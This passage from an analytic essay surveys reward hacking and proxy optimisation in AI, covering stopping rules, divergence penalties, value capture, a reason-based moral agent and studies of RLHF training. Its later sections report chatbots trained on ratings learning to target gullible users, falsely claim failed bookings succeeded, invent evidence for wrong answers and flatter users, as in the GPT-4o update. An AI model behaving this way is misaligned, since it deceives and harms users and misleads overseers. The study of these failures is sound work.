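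Collecting more data raises the limit on the gain very slowly. If p is 1, 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.8σ and 300,000 allow 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1 per cent for M itself. Log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent. They used best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, and have yet to test the law with human raters or full training runs. If the law holds, developers can't expect more comparisons to remove the need to limit optimisation.

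### Stopping early

Gao's curves show when to stop only if someone can measure the gold score. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that needs only the proxy and a limit on how wrong it can be. The rule builds on their geometric picture, in which the possible visit counts form a solid and training has to change direction whenever it reaches a face. The designers express the limit as an angle θ, the largest they think possible between the directions of the proxy and the true reward.

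After a turn, the path of training makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, so it can be up to φ + θ away from the true reward's direction. If that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the next step might lower the true return, so training should stop.

Suppose θ is 30 degrees. If a path's angle from the proxy's direction, φ, is 50 degrees, the path is at most 80 degrees from the true reward's direction, so following it still raises the true return. After another turn, φ might be 65 degrees. The path could then be 95 degrees from the true reward's direction, and following it would lower the true return. Developers don't have to measure φ directly, because they can infer it from how much proxy return each unit of distance adds. With θ at 30 degrees, they stop when that amount falls below half of its highest possible value, since sin 30° = 0.5.

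The rule prevented over-optimisation in every one of the researchers' small artificial environments, but it gave up an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because training stops as soon as the reward would start to fall under at least one reward function within the angle θ, even though it would still rise under most of the others. If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule may not prevent over-optimisation.

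Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by comparing the proxy with expert judgement or, for a learned reward, from the amount of training data. A video platform could ask a sample of viewers whether their evenings had been well spent, then compare their answers with watch time. Setting a reliable upper limit on the angle would be harder, because the viewers whom the platform harms most may be the least likely to answer.

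### Staying close to a reference policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they already know. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. It starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and calls a reward function a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

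Their traffic test again uses average speed as a proxy for commute time. The two are correlated under human driving, but self-driving cars trained on average speed learned to block the slip roads. Human drivers rarely stop on a slip road permanently, so the correlation had never been observed under those conditions.

The remedy is to penalise the new policy for reaching situations that were rare under the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

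true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy differs from the reference policy in how often it visits each combination of situation and action. It is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

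Suppose r is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A cautious policy raises the proxy by 0.5 with a χ² of 0.36, so the penalty is 0.6 × √0.36 = 0.36. Its true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.36)/0.8, or about 0.18. A bolder policy raises the proxy by 1 with a χ² of 4, so the penalty is 0.6 × √4 = 1.2. Its true gain is at least (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so it may have lowered the true reward. Training on the proxy minus the penalty favours the cautious policy.

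This penalty differs from the drift penalty in RLHF in two ways. First, it discourages extreme departures much more strongly. A reply that becomes fifty times as likely adds 3.9 to the KL divergence each time the policy gives it, but 49 to χ². Second, it also compares the situations that the policies reach, whereas the usual penalty compares only their choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, one policy made almost the same choices as the reference policy, giving only slightly less insulin each time. The small differences accumulated, and patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

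The table shows the true reward in four tests, where higher is better. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. In the glucose simulation, the proxy favoured saving money on insulin, while the true reward measured the patient's health. In the RLHF test, a large reward model provided the true reward and a smaller one provided the proxy.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) | RLHF |
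|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Unrestrained training was disastrous in all four tests, and the new penalty prevented this each time. In RLHF, where each conversation has a single reply, the two penalties differ only in the choice of divergence, and their results differ little. One cell is blank because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the larger reward model, having found that a policy could hack that as well with enough optimisation.

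In traffic and glucose control, the χ² penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11 per cent. Much better pandemic policies existed, but staying close to the reference policy kept training from finding them. These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer couldn't observe the true reward.

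### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

The correlation r does not determine exactly how the true reward differs from the proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) therefore train a policy to maximise its lowest return across all reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy.

It helps to think of the true reward as two parts. One part follows the proxy with strength r. The other, with strength √(1 − r²), is uncorrelated with it and could be anything. For any given policy, the worst case is that the unknown part is lowest in precisely the situations that the policy visits more often than the reference policy did. The worst-case gain then works out as

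r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For the cautious policy above, this is 0.4 − 0.6 × √0.11, or about 0.20, a slightly better guarantee than 0.18. For the bolder policy it is about −0.24.

On the same tasks, this method did far better than Laidlaw's in the worst case. It scored −268 in traffic, compared with about −19,600 for Laidlaw's, and −1.7 in glucose control, compared with −27.5. On the true reward, it did slightly better in glucose control and worse in traffic and RLHF. In the pandemic task, it scored −11.01, while Laidlaw's method scored −12.84, below the reference policy's −12.01.

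The reference policy scores 0 in the worst case by construction. Liu and colleagues report only negative worst-case scores for the general method, so none of its policies was guaranteed to beat the reference. With a well-chosen r, however, they all did so on the actual true reward. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. When those were the proxy's own features, the worst-case score rose to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. In the case that matters most for moral goals, where the possible rewards could include features that the proxy lacked, such as political cost, the score fell below zero again and the guarantee was lost.

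The second version does help people examine a system. It gives the weights of the worst-case reward, which indicate the feature a policy puts most at risk. For the traffic policy trained with the general method, nearly all the weight fell on the gap between cars.

All of this depends on choosing r well. The next table compares the true reward at the value the researchers selected with the true reward at a poorly chosen one.

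| Task | Reference policy | Selected r | Poor choice of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −750 (r = 0.3) | −1,337 (r = 0.9) |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −11.01 (r = 0.7) | −19.21 (r = 0.4) |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −48.2 (r = 0.9) | −169.3 (r = 0.1) |

Trusting the proxy too much predictably does harm, but in the pandemic and glucose tests the harm came from trusting it too little, which should have kept the policy close to the reference. Training evidently failed to find the cautious policy that the theory describes, perhaps because it has to estimate how much the visits have changed. A developer therefore can't simply assume a low correlation as a precaution.

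Liu and colleagues propose estimating r from a sample of cases in which someone has determined the true reward. For moral goals, this would mean carefully judging real cases, which takes a lot of work but is possible. However, a proxy can correlate well with the true reward overall and still be inaccurate for some groups. Medical cost might correlate well with medical need across all of a hospital's patients while understating the needs of Black patients, because a minority has little influence on the overall correlation.

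### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Laidlaw and colleagues also mention methods that try to infer the true reward from the stated one and its context. The best known is inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017. It assumes the designers chose the reward function because it produced good behaviour in the settings they had in mind, so the function is good evidence about what they want in those settings and weak evidence elsewhere.

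The method starts with several hypotheses about the true reward. For each one, it estimates how well the stated reward would have worked in the designers' test environment if that hypothesis were true. The better it would have worked, the more likely the designers were to choose it, and Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a probability for each hypothesis. In a new setting, the system plans cautiously, taking into account every hypothesis that remains plausible.

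Suppose designers reward a care-home robot for finishing its rounds quickly, and test it only during the day. The robot considers two hypotheses about what they want. Either only speed matters, or speed matters but waking a resident is bad. Nobody was asleep during the tests, so the reward worked equally well under both hypotheses, and the designers' choice of it isn't evidence for either one. At night, the robot can save ten minutes by taking a noisy route past the bedrooms instead of a quiet one. Compared with the quiet route, the noisy route is worth 10 if only speed matters and −40 if waking people is bad. If the robot gives the second hypothesis a probability above 20 per cent, the quiet route has the higher expected value. Had the designers tested the robot at night and kept the same reward, the second hypothesis would have become much less likely.

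Assistance games extend the idea to a continuing relationship. A person and a robot share a goal, but only the person knows what it is, and the robot learns about it from what the person does. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a resident would like her room rearranged, worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance that she would hate it, worth −20. Rearranging it without asking has an expected value of −2, whereas asking first and going ahead only if she agrees has an expected value of 6. The robot should also let her switch it off, because her wish to do so is evidence that it is doing harm.

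These methods make the system cautious when it is uncertain, so it can still act boldly where the evidence is good. But they work only if the hypotheses it considers include the right one. A robot whose designers never considered sleep has no reason to take the quiet route. The robot also loses its reason to ask once it becomes confident, even if it is wrong. More generally, Neth doubts that having an AI system learn people's preferences is any easier than constructing a proxy.

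### Changing the proxy and "chill optimization"

If a proxy works only for a while, developers could replace it when it stops working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalise this using a feature's sensitivity, which is how much true utility changes when that feature gets slightly more of the budget. In their recommender example, with revenue at 2 and diversity at 6, extra budget raises true utility at a rate of 0.25 per unit if it goes to revenue and 0.08 if it goes to diversity. Moving some budget from diversity to revenue therefore raises true utility. Their proxy always contains the features that currently have the highest and lowest sensitivity, while all the others stay fixed. They prove that this leads to the best possible state if their Compactness condition holds.

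Neth objects that designers cannot meet the method's requirements. They would have to measure every feature at some point, know how much each contributes to true utility, and hold constant the features outside the current proxy, some of which they may be unable to observe. A designer who could do all this would have little need for a proxy. Neth still accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure. Using several proxies at once also helps, but they may all leave out the same thing. In the RLHF test by Liu and colleagues, using a group of reward models raised the true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12, while worst-case training raised it to 16.32.

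Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less of developers. They construct the best proxy they can and begin to optimise it. They need to notice whether things are getting better or worse, but they don't need to measure true utility. If things get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and start again. This limits the damage, but it won't necessarily find the best state or even improve on the starting point, since the decline may begin at once.

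Neth finds this plausible for public policy, although a government may have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a failing target. It is also plausible for AI if the system lets people switch it off. Noticing the decline is harder. Harm to well-being often appears late, and even when a video platform's viders become unhappier, the platform has to work out whether its software or something else, such as a recession, is responsible. A mistake would either end useful training or let the harm continue.

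For some goals the requirement is realistic. Staff in a care home can tell within days that residents are sleeping badly, even if nobody can say how much sleep is worth. But detecting slow or hidden harms, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot, would require following users for months and comparing them with similar people who don't use it. A developer that trains a new version every few weeks would have trained several more before the results arrived.

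### When the status quo is unjust

All methods that rely on a reference policy treat departing from it as a risk. Neth connects this attitude with Chesterton's fence, the principle that people shouldn't remove a fence until they know why somebody put it up. The advice is good when existing practice reflects knowledge that the proxy lacks, but it can also protect practices that exist to exclude people.

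Suppose a hospital replaces its cost-based software with a better measure of need and uses its past enrolments as the reference policy. In the simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues, selecting patients by their illnesses raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That change alone gives a χ² of about 0.57. If the new measure has a correlation of 0.8 with true need, the penalty is about 0.45, so the reform would have to raise the new measure by more than 0.45 standard deviations before Laidlaw's formula guaranteed any improvement. The penalty would be the same for an equally large change in enrolments that created an injustice instead of correcting one.

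An untried remedy fares even worse, because the formula applies only to policies that stay within situations and actions the reference policy sometimes produces. If the hospital has never paid for patients' transport to appointments, the formula gives no guarantee for a policy that does, and in the worst case that policy's true reward could be arbitrarily low. The definition of hacking also favours existing practice, since a system that preserves the old racial disparity exactly does no worse than the reference policy and so does not count as hacking.

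Supporters of restraint can reply that the reference policy need not be the status quo. The hospital could ask a panel of doctors and patients to decide a sample of cases without seeing costs, then train the system to stay close to the panel's decisions. It could also move in stages, making each new policy the reference once people had confirmed it was an improvement. Both approaches are sensible, but working in stages makes patients whom the old rule passed over wait longer for care. Using a panel can help them sooner, but the hospital must decide who sits on it, and a system trained to stay close to its decisions will preserve the panel's mistakes as well as its good judgement.

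## The case against making moral goals into quantities to maximise

A hospital that trains its software to match a panel's decisions may have a better standard than last year's enrolments, but the software still maximises a number. Supporters of the fourth position object to this for different reasons. Some accept that a correct measure of value may exist but think nobody could ever use it. Others deny that moral values can always be placed on one scale. Another objection is that people give up something important when they rely on a fixed measure, even a fairly good one, instead of deciding for themselves.

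### Value capture

A relative of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen went on holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily targets. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

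In value capture, a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters a simplified version of those values, often a number, in their surroundings. The simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning, and they don't adapt it to their own circumstances. This is value capture even if they adopted the number willingly.

Institutions can also be captured. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. Its committee issued the ranking with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intent on rising in the ranking, although a higher rank brought no concrete reward. Nguyen distinguishes this from a response to incentives. When a magazine began ranking American law schools, schools with missions that the formula didn't measure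 lost applicants and donations, so administrators had to chase the ranking whatever they personally valued. Most applicants, by contrast, seem to have come to care about the ranking itself.

Metrics do harm partly by leaving things out. Institutions need stable measures that every office can apply in the same way, so they favour what is easy to count. But Nguyen also regards working out what their values mean in their own lives as a core part of how people govern themselves. Someone who adopts a ready-made measure stops doing this, and so loses something even if the measure serves them well.

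Using a proxy does not have to end this way. Someone can count steps for a few months, consider whether they feel any healthier, and drop the target if they don't. They still judge the target by their fuller idea of health. A developer can do the same with a reward model, but it can also keep saying it wants honest advice while judging every new version by users' ratings. The policy in training can't correct this, because ordinary reinforcement learning has no step that checks whether the ratings still serve honesty.

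### Neth's dilemma

According to Neth, value capture does much of its harm through its consequences, because fully optimising a proxy minimises whatever the proxy leaves out. Anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising a utility function therefore faces a dilemma. A function that responds to everything that matters is too broad for anyone to write down, but maximising a narrow function that is easy to write down and use eventually does harm.

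Suppose a care home wants its residents to live well. No manager could calculate a broad function that covered their pain, dignity, friendships and freedom to take risks. A narrow function might count falls, which the home could bring close to zero by keeping everyone in bed.

One alternative to writing down a function is to require only that an agent's preferences be consistent. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they were maximising some utility function. One axiom is that a person who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Neth replies that consistency is far too weak a requirement, because an AI system could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone.

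Neth concludes that maximising a function is often a self-defeating way to make decisions in the long run, and applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to policies that focus only on GDP. The argument doesn't show that goodness isn't a quantity, because Neth assumes that there is a correct way to trade off values.

### What preferences leave out

Many alignment researchers hope to avoid writing a utility function by learning people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the "preferentist" assumptions behind this work: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that a utility or reward function can represent those preferences, and that an aligned AI system maximises preference satisfaction.

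A preference records only that somebody ranks one option above another. Suppose a patient prefers Dr Shah to Dr Lund, either because Dr Shah is honest or because his surgery is nearby. If he retires, her ranking alone doesn't show whether an AI assistant should look for an honest doctor or a nearby one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, so a system has to account for those values to predict which new choices people would endorse.

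Some options also can't be ranked against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better without thinking them equally good. A utility function has to give each option a number, so it must either rank one higher or treat them as equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would make moving the better option, yet she might still be unable to say which is better.

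A range of values can represent her position better. Suppose staying is worth between 2 and 8, moving is worth between 4 and 6, and one option beats another only if its whole range is higher. Then neither option beats the other, even if the value of moving rises by 0.1. But this gives an AI system no basis for choosing between them.

Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system meant to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a definition of alignment based only on expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want.

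A preferentist could reply that a richer utility function would solve at least some of these problems, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. For instance, a function that scores whole histories can value keeping a promise, whereas a sum of rewards for single steps can do so only if the description of each situation includes the promise. But so many functions of this kind fit a person's behaviour that nobody could infer the right one, and many are too complex to calculate. The richer function is therefore subject to the first half of Neth's dilemma.

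### Social roles and incomplete contracts

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate. Suppose a student asks an AI tutor for the answer to a homework problem. She would prefer to be told, but a good tutor would probably help her work it out. Students, parents and teachers could agree on that standard while disagreeing about what education is ultimately for. An AI medical adviser would need a different standard. Since each role would have its own standards, nobody would have to combine all human values into one ranking.

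This proposal depends on fair negotiations, and the people with the most at stake may have the least say in them. It also leaves open how developers would build the standard into the system. If they ask people which replies suit a good tutor, train a reward model on the answers and optimise the tutor against it, the tutor is maximising a score again. That score is still a proxy, though it may be a better one because "Is this good tutoring?" is a more precise question than "Which reply do you prefer?".

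In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions with incomplete contracts. No contract can cover every situation. Suppose a care worker's contract says that residents must be washed and dressed by nine. It doesn't mention gentleness, but the worker knows she may not be rough with a resident who is slow. The law, professional standards and ordinary decency fill in what the contract omits, and a court may treat some of these norms as implied terms. A robot trained only on a reward for finishing by nine has no such norms to fill the gap, so nothing in its training discourages it from handling residents roughly to finish on time.

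The comparison suggests that designers should write better rewards and also build systems that can use outside norms. Language models make this more realistic because they have learned a great deal about such norms from human writing. But the robot could know a norm and still not act on it. The care worker is also motivated by conscience and by the risk of losing a reputation or a job, whereas the robot will follow the norm reliably only if its design or training makes it do so.

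### An agent that learns reasons

Moral reasons can still matter after stronger reasons have outweighed them. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that someone who rightly breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child may still need to apologise.

Dargasz built an agent that keeps moral reasons separate from rewards and tested it in the river and narrow bridge environment. The designers first specify which morally relevant facts the agent can detect, such as that someone is in the water. The agent starts with no moral rules, then learns rules that link a fact to an obligation and a ranking that determines which rule prevails in a conflict.

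Obligations affect the agent's behaviour in two ways. A prohibition rules out the actions that would probably break it, and the agent chooses the remaining action that is best for its delivery. When the agent has a moral goal, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that purpose takes control instead.

A moral judge watches what the agent does. The judge could be a person or a group, though Dargasz used a program in the tests. When the judge disagrees with an action, it names the obligation the agent should have followed and the fact that created that obligation. The agent adds this rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it was following.

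Suppose the agent is on the bridge, directly above a pedestrian on the map, and somebody else is in the river. It has learned to rescue people in the water and not to push people off the bridge, but it has not yet ranked the two rules. It can move up, down, left or right, pull someone out, or wait.

The quickest route to the swimmer is down, so the rescue rule permits only that move. The rule against pushing permits every move except that one. No action satisfies both rules, and the agent has no ranking of them, so it picks one rule at random. If it picks the rule against pushing, the filter removes the move down, and the agent moves left, the best remaining step for its delivery.

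The judge objects that the agent should have gone to rescue somebody who was in the water. The agent then ranks rescuing above not pushing. The next time it faces the same conflict, the rescue network takes control and moves the agent down, even though this may knock the pedestrian into the river.

Many people would reject that ranking. Dargasz defends it on the grounds that the judge doesn't know how long the swimmer can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push the pedestrian in. A critic can at least see which ranking to challenge. That would be much harder if the same priority were implicit in a learned reward.

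In 1,000 test runs, the agent always delivered its package and completed a rescue in all 631 runs in which somebody fell into the water. It pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, which was also the number of runs in which its duties conflicted. An agent trained by ethical embedding did better. It pushed nobody and completed a rescue in all 874 of its runs in which somebody fell in, because it had learned that it could wait a moment for the pedestrian to move and still reach the swimmer in time.

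Dargasz objects that this agent had learned a quirk of the simulation, and that designers shouldn't want moral priorities to depend on such quirks. A further test gives this some support. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, an agent trained by ethical embedding made only 61 rescues in 791 runs with a fall. The reason-based agent also made only 99 in 396. Its ranking of duties still applied, but its rescue network kept sending it to the old place. Retraining that network solved the problem, while ethical embedding needed a new ethical weight and a completely retrained agent.

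The reason-based agent also ignores probabilities. Dargasz ran another 1,000 tests that started from the conflict on the bridge, with a 50 per cent chance that a collision would push the pedestrian in. When a swimmer had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the agent made 761 rescues and pushed people in 456 times. When the chance of drowning rose to 30 per cent, it made 413 rescues but still pushed people in 450 times. Dargasz accepts that a judge might reasonably want such odds to affect the ranking, and that the current design has no straightforward way to include them.

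### Whether a correction is just another reward

The agent doesn't search for behaviour that minimises the judge's corrections. A correction changes a rule or a ranking, while the neural networks train on separate rewards that do not depend on the judge, so the agent gains nothing by deceiving the judge. A sceptic can object that the corrections are also a training signal, which makes whatever the judge accepts a proxy. This objection doesn't refute the claim that a system can learn moral priorities without maximising a score for them.

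The objection succeeds against the stronger claim that correction closes the proxy gap. The judge's views are a proxy for sound moral reasoning, and they may be wrong. Dargasz has no settled account of what makes such reasoning sound or of who should have the authority to judge it. The designers also choose which facts the agent can detect. If the agent can't detect that people are waiting to cross the bridge, the judge can't cite this as a reason, and the agent may optimise its deliveries to their detriment.

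The sceptic has a stronger case about language models, which don't store their moral priorities in a list that somebody can edit. To teach such a model from a judge's reasons, developers would probably have to adjust its parameters to fit the judge's corrections, which means optimising a score.

### The rewards that remain

Dargasz's agent learns from rewards how to carry out its obligations, and these rewards are again imperfect proxies. The judge wanted the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it. Training penalised it only for pushing people off, so it learned to step onto an occupied bridge as long as it didn't knock anyone into the water. The judge also wanted the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first. It was rewarded only once nobody was left in the water, so it started with the nearest person, who was sometimes someone it had just pushed in.

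The filter also relies on a trained network, which can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In one test, Dargasz trained the agent with a person standing on one of two bridges, then moved the person to the other bridge. The network no longer recognised the danger, and the agent pushed the person off 438 times in 1,000 runs without ever registering a conflict between its duties.

These results show that the reason-based agent is still subject to reward misspecification, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that rewards needn't settle moral conflicts. The ranking determines whether a rescue takes priority over a pedestrian's safety, so the reward for a rescue can simply be 1, and nobody has to calculate how much a rescue is worth relative to pushing a pedestrian.

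The design also removes the incentive to push people into the water to rescue them, because the delivery network gets no reward for rescues. The rescue network takes control only when someone is already in the water, and each of its training runs ended once everyone was out, so causing more accidents would only have delayed its reward.

### Comparing options without maximising a score

Public bodies often can't avoid comparing moral claims. Suppose a health service has 100 places on a care programme and 1,000 patients who would benefit. Every patient has a reason to receive a place, and a rule that people in need should get help doesn't determine whose need is greatest. Dargasz's agent breaks such ties at random, which would be hard to defend if some patients were much sicker than others. The service needs some measure of illness, as did the researchers who showed that software predicting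 medical costs had passed over sicker Black patients.

This is a decisive reply to anyone who thinks moral matters should never be put into numbers. It has less force against Nguyen and Neth, who both allow some use of proxies. The health service could rank patients by a measure of need, let doctors depart from the ranking if they give reasons, and revise the measure when some patients turn out to be more ill than others with the same score. It could then compare patients without training anything to maximise the score.

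But this arrangement depends on people continuing to use their judgement, and the Human Development Index shows that even a prominent warning may not be enough to ensure that they do. Judgement can also fail, as when the doctors who could overrule the cost-based software did little to correct it. A published score at least gives a rejected patient something definite to challenge.

The reply does less to answer the argument that some values have no common scale. A government can choose to fund a hospice instead of a school without showing that either was better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are sometimes willing to weigh different values against each other for a narrow purpose, and they think reward learning can be suitable there. For example, a hospital board could agree on weights for a single programme and publish them. But a general-purpose chatbot answers questions about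 grief, money and politics, and people who accept a trade-off in one area may reject it in another.

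## Does approval track what is good for people?

Developers who train a chatbot on people's judgements assume that people approve of what is good for them. They also need this to stay true during training, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever wins approval, whether or not it is good for people. The same applies when reward models or AI judges replace human raters.

To test whether approval tracks what is good for people, researchers need a separate measure of what is good for them. No perfect measure exists, so every study uses a substitute, such as an answer key or the judgment of strangers, and its findings are only as reliable as that substitute. Many of the studies concern sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

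### Training on users' ratings

Companies get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free and have a commercial interest in pleasing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what training on such ratings can lead to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that initially behaved well in nearly all their tests, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

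The chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. As a therapist, it encouraged users to take drugs or steal if they wanted to. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing, the chatbot claimed the booking had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. If users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks. In political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

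Part of this follows from the design, because the researchers set up the simulated users to reward such replies. They therefore repeated the therapy test with a mixed population, in which as few as 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. The background text for the 2 per cent suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage only these users and give everyone else appropriate advice, even when the text did not describe the 2 per cent as gullible.

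Even if only a few users prefer encouragement to sound advice, a chatbot can earn higher ratings by treating them differently. Suppose 98 users out of 100 give 1 point for sound advice and 0 for encouragement, while the other two do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 points and giving everyone encouragement earns 2, but a chatbot that can tell the users apart can earn all 100 by giving each the response they prefer. A developer watching average satisfaction would see it rise from 98 to 100 per cent and might take this as an improvement.

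Standard tests wouldn't have revealed the problem either. When 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues had a chatbot from the therapy test write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The researchers relied on another language model, GPT-4o-mini, for most of their measurements of harm. Its judgments seem reliable enough when a therapist recommends drugs, but language models were worse at recognising subtle steering, so the study may understate such steering. Because no real people took part, the experiment shows what training on exploitable ratings can produce, but not how many real users give such ratings.

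### Wrong answers that persuade people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human raters. A small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning on a reward model, then gave 35 people three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. To motivate the raters, they paid $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a similar test, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a computer program worked.

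The table shows results for three sources of reward. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments by people with no time limit | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
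| Passing the two simplest tests of a program | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases, the model's accuracy barely changed, but it got better at defending its mistakes. Before training, its argument for a wrong answer might begin by supporting one choice and end by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented statistics and other evidence that raters found convincing. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, but convincing arguments scored well, so training made them more common whether or not they were true.

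Wen and colleagues used an answer key as a stand-in for what is good for people. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answers to the reading questions, and each program was run against about 34 tests. When the key was used as the reward, the model became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the problem came from rewarding approval, not from the training method. But almost no moral questions have such a key. A developer who trained a chatbot to give ethical advice could see approval rise too, with no simple way to check whether the advice had improved.

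### Reward models and missing caveats

A reward model trained to imitate people's judgments may judge badly even if the people judge well. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one flawed. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys wrote or revised questions about law, policy and compliance, along with a good answer to each. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to contain one flaw, such as citing a false authority or leaving out a step in the reasoning, while keeping its length and structure. Three law students checked these pairs. The other 419 pairs came from an existing general test.

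Eight publicly available reward models preferred the good answer in between 67.5 and 84.1 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They did particularly badly on some flaws. When the flawed answer had lost its appropriate caveats, one reward model preferred the good answer only 21.4 per cent of the time, and the best did so 77.1 per cent of the time. Someone deciding whether to sign a contract may need the caveat more than anything else in the answer, so preferring an answer without it is a failure of honesty as well as of legal drafting. Larger reward models did not always do better. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9 per cent, while one with 3 billion averaged 82.8 per cent.

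Good conduct here means what two attorneys considered a good answer, a standard that is reasonable for legal questions but would be more contentious for moral ones. The percentages describe answers that GPT-5-mini wrote on request, not answers from a chatbot trained against these reward models. The test therefore identifies weaknesses that training could exploit, but it doesn't measure how often training would exploit them.

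### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest account of the update, explains that the company already trained the model on several reward signals at once, including whether its answers were correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. The update also included changes to the chatbot's memory and more recent data.

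OpenAI finished releasing the new version on 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, the honest reply gets the higher total as long as ratings have less than a third of the weight. Above that share, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores the honest reply higher.

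Users' approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the update. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. It had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

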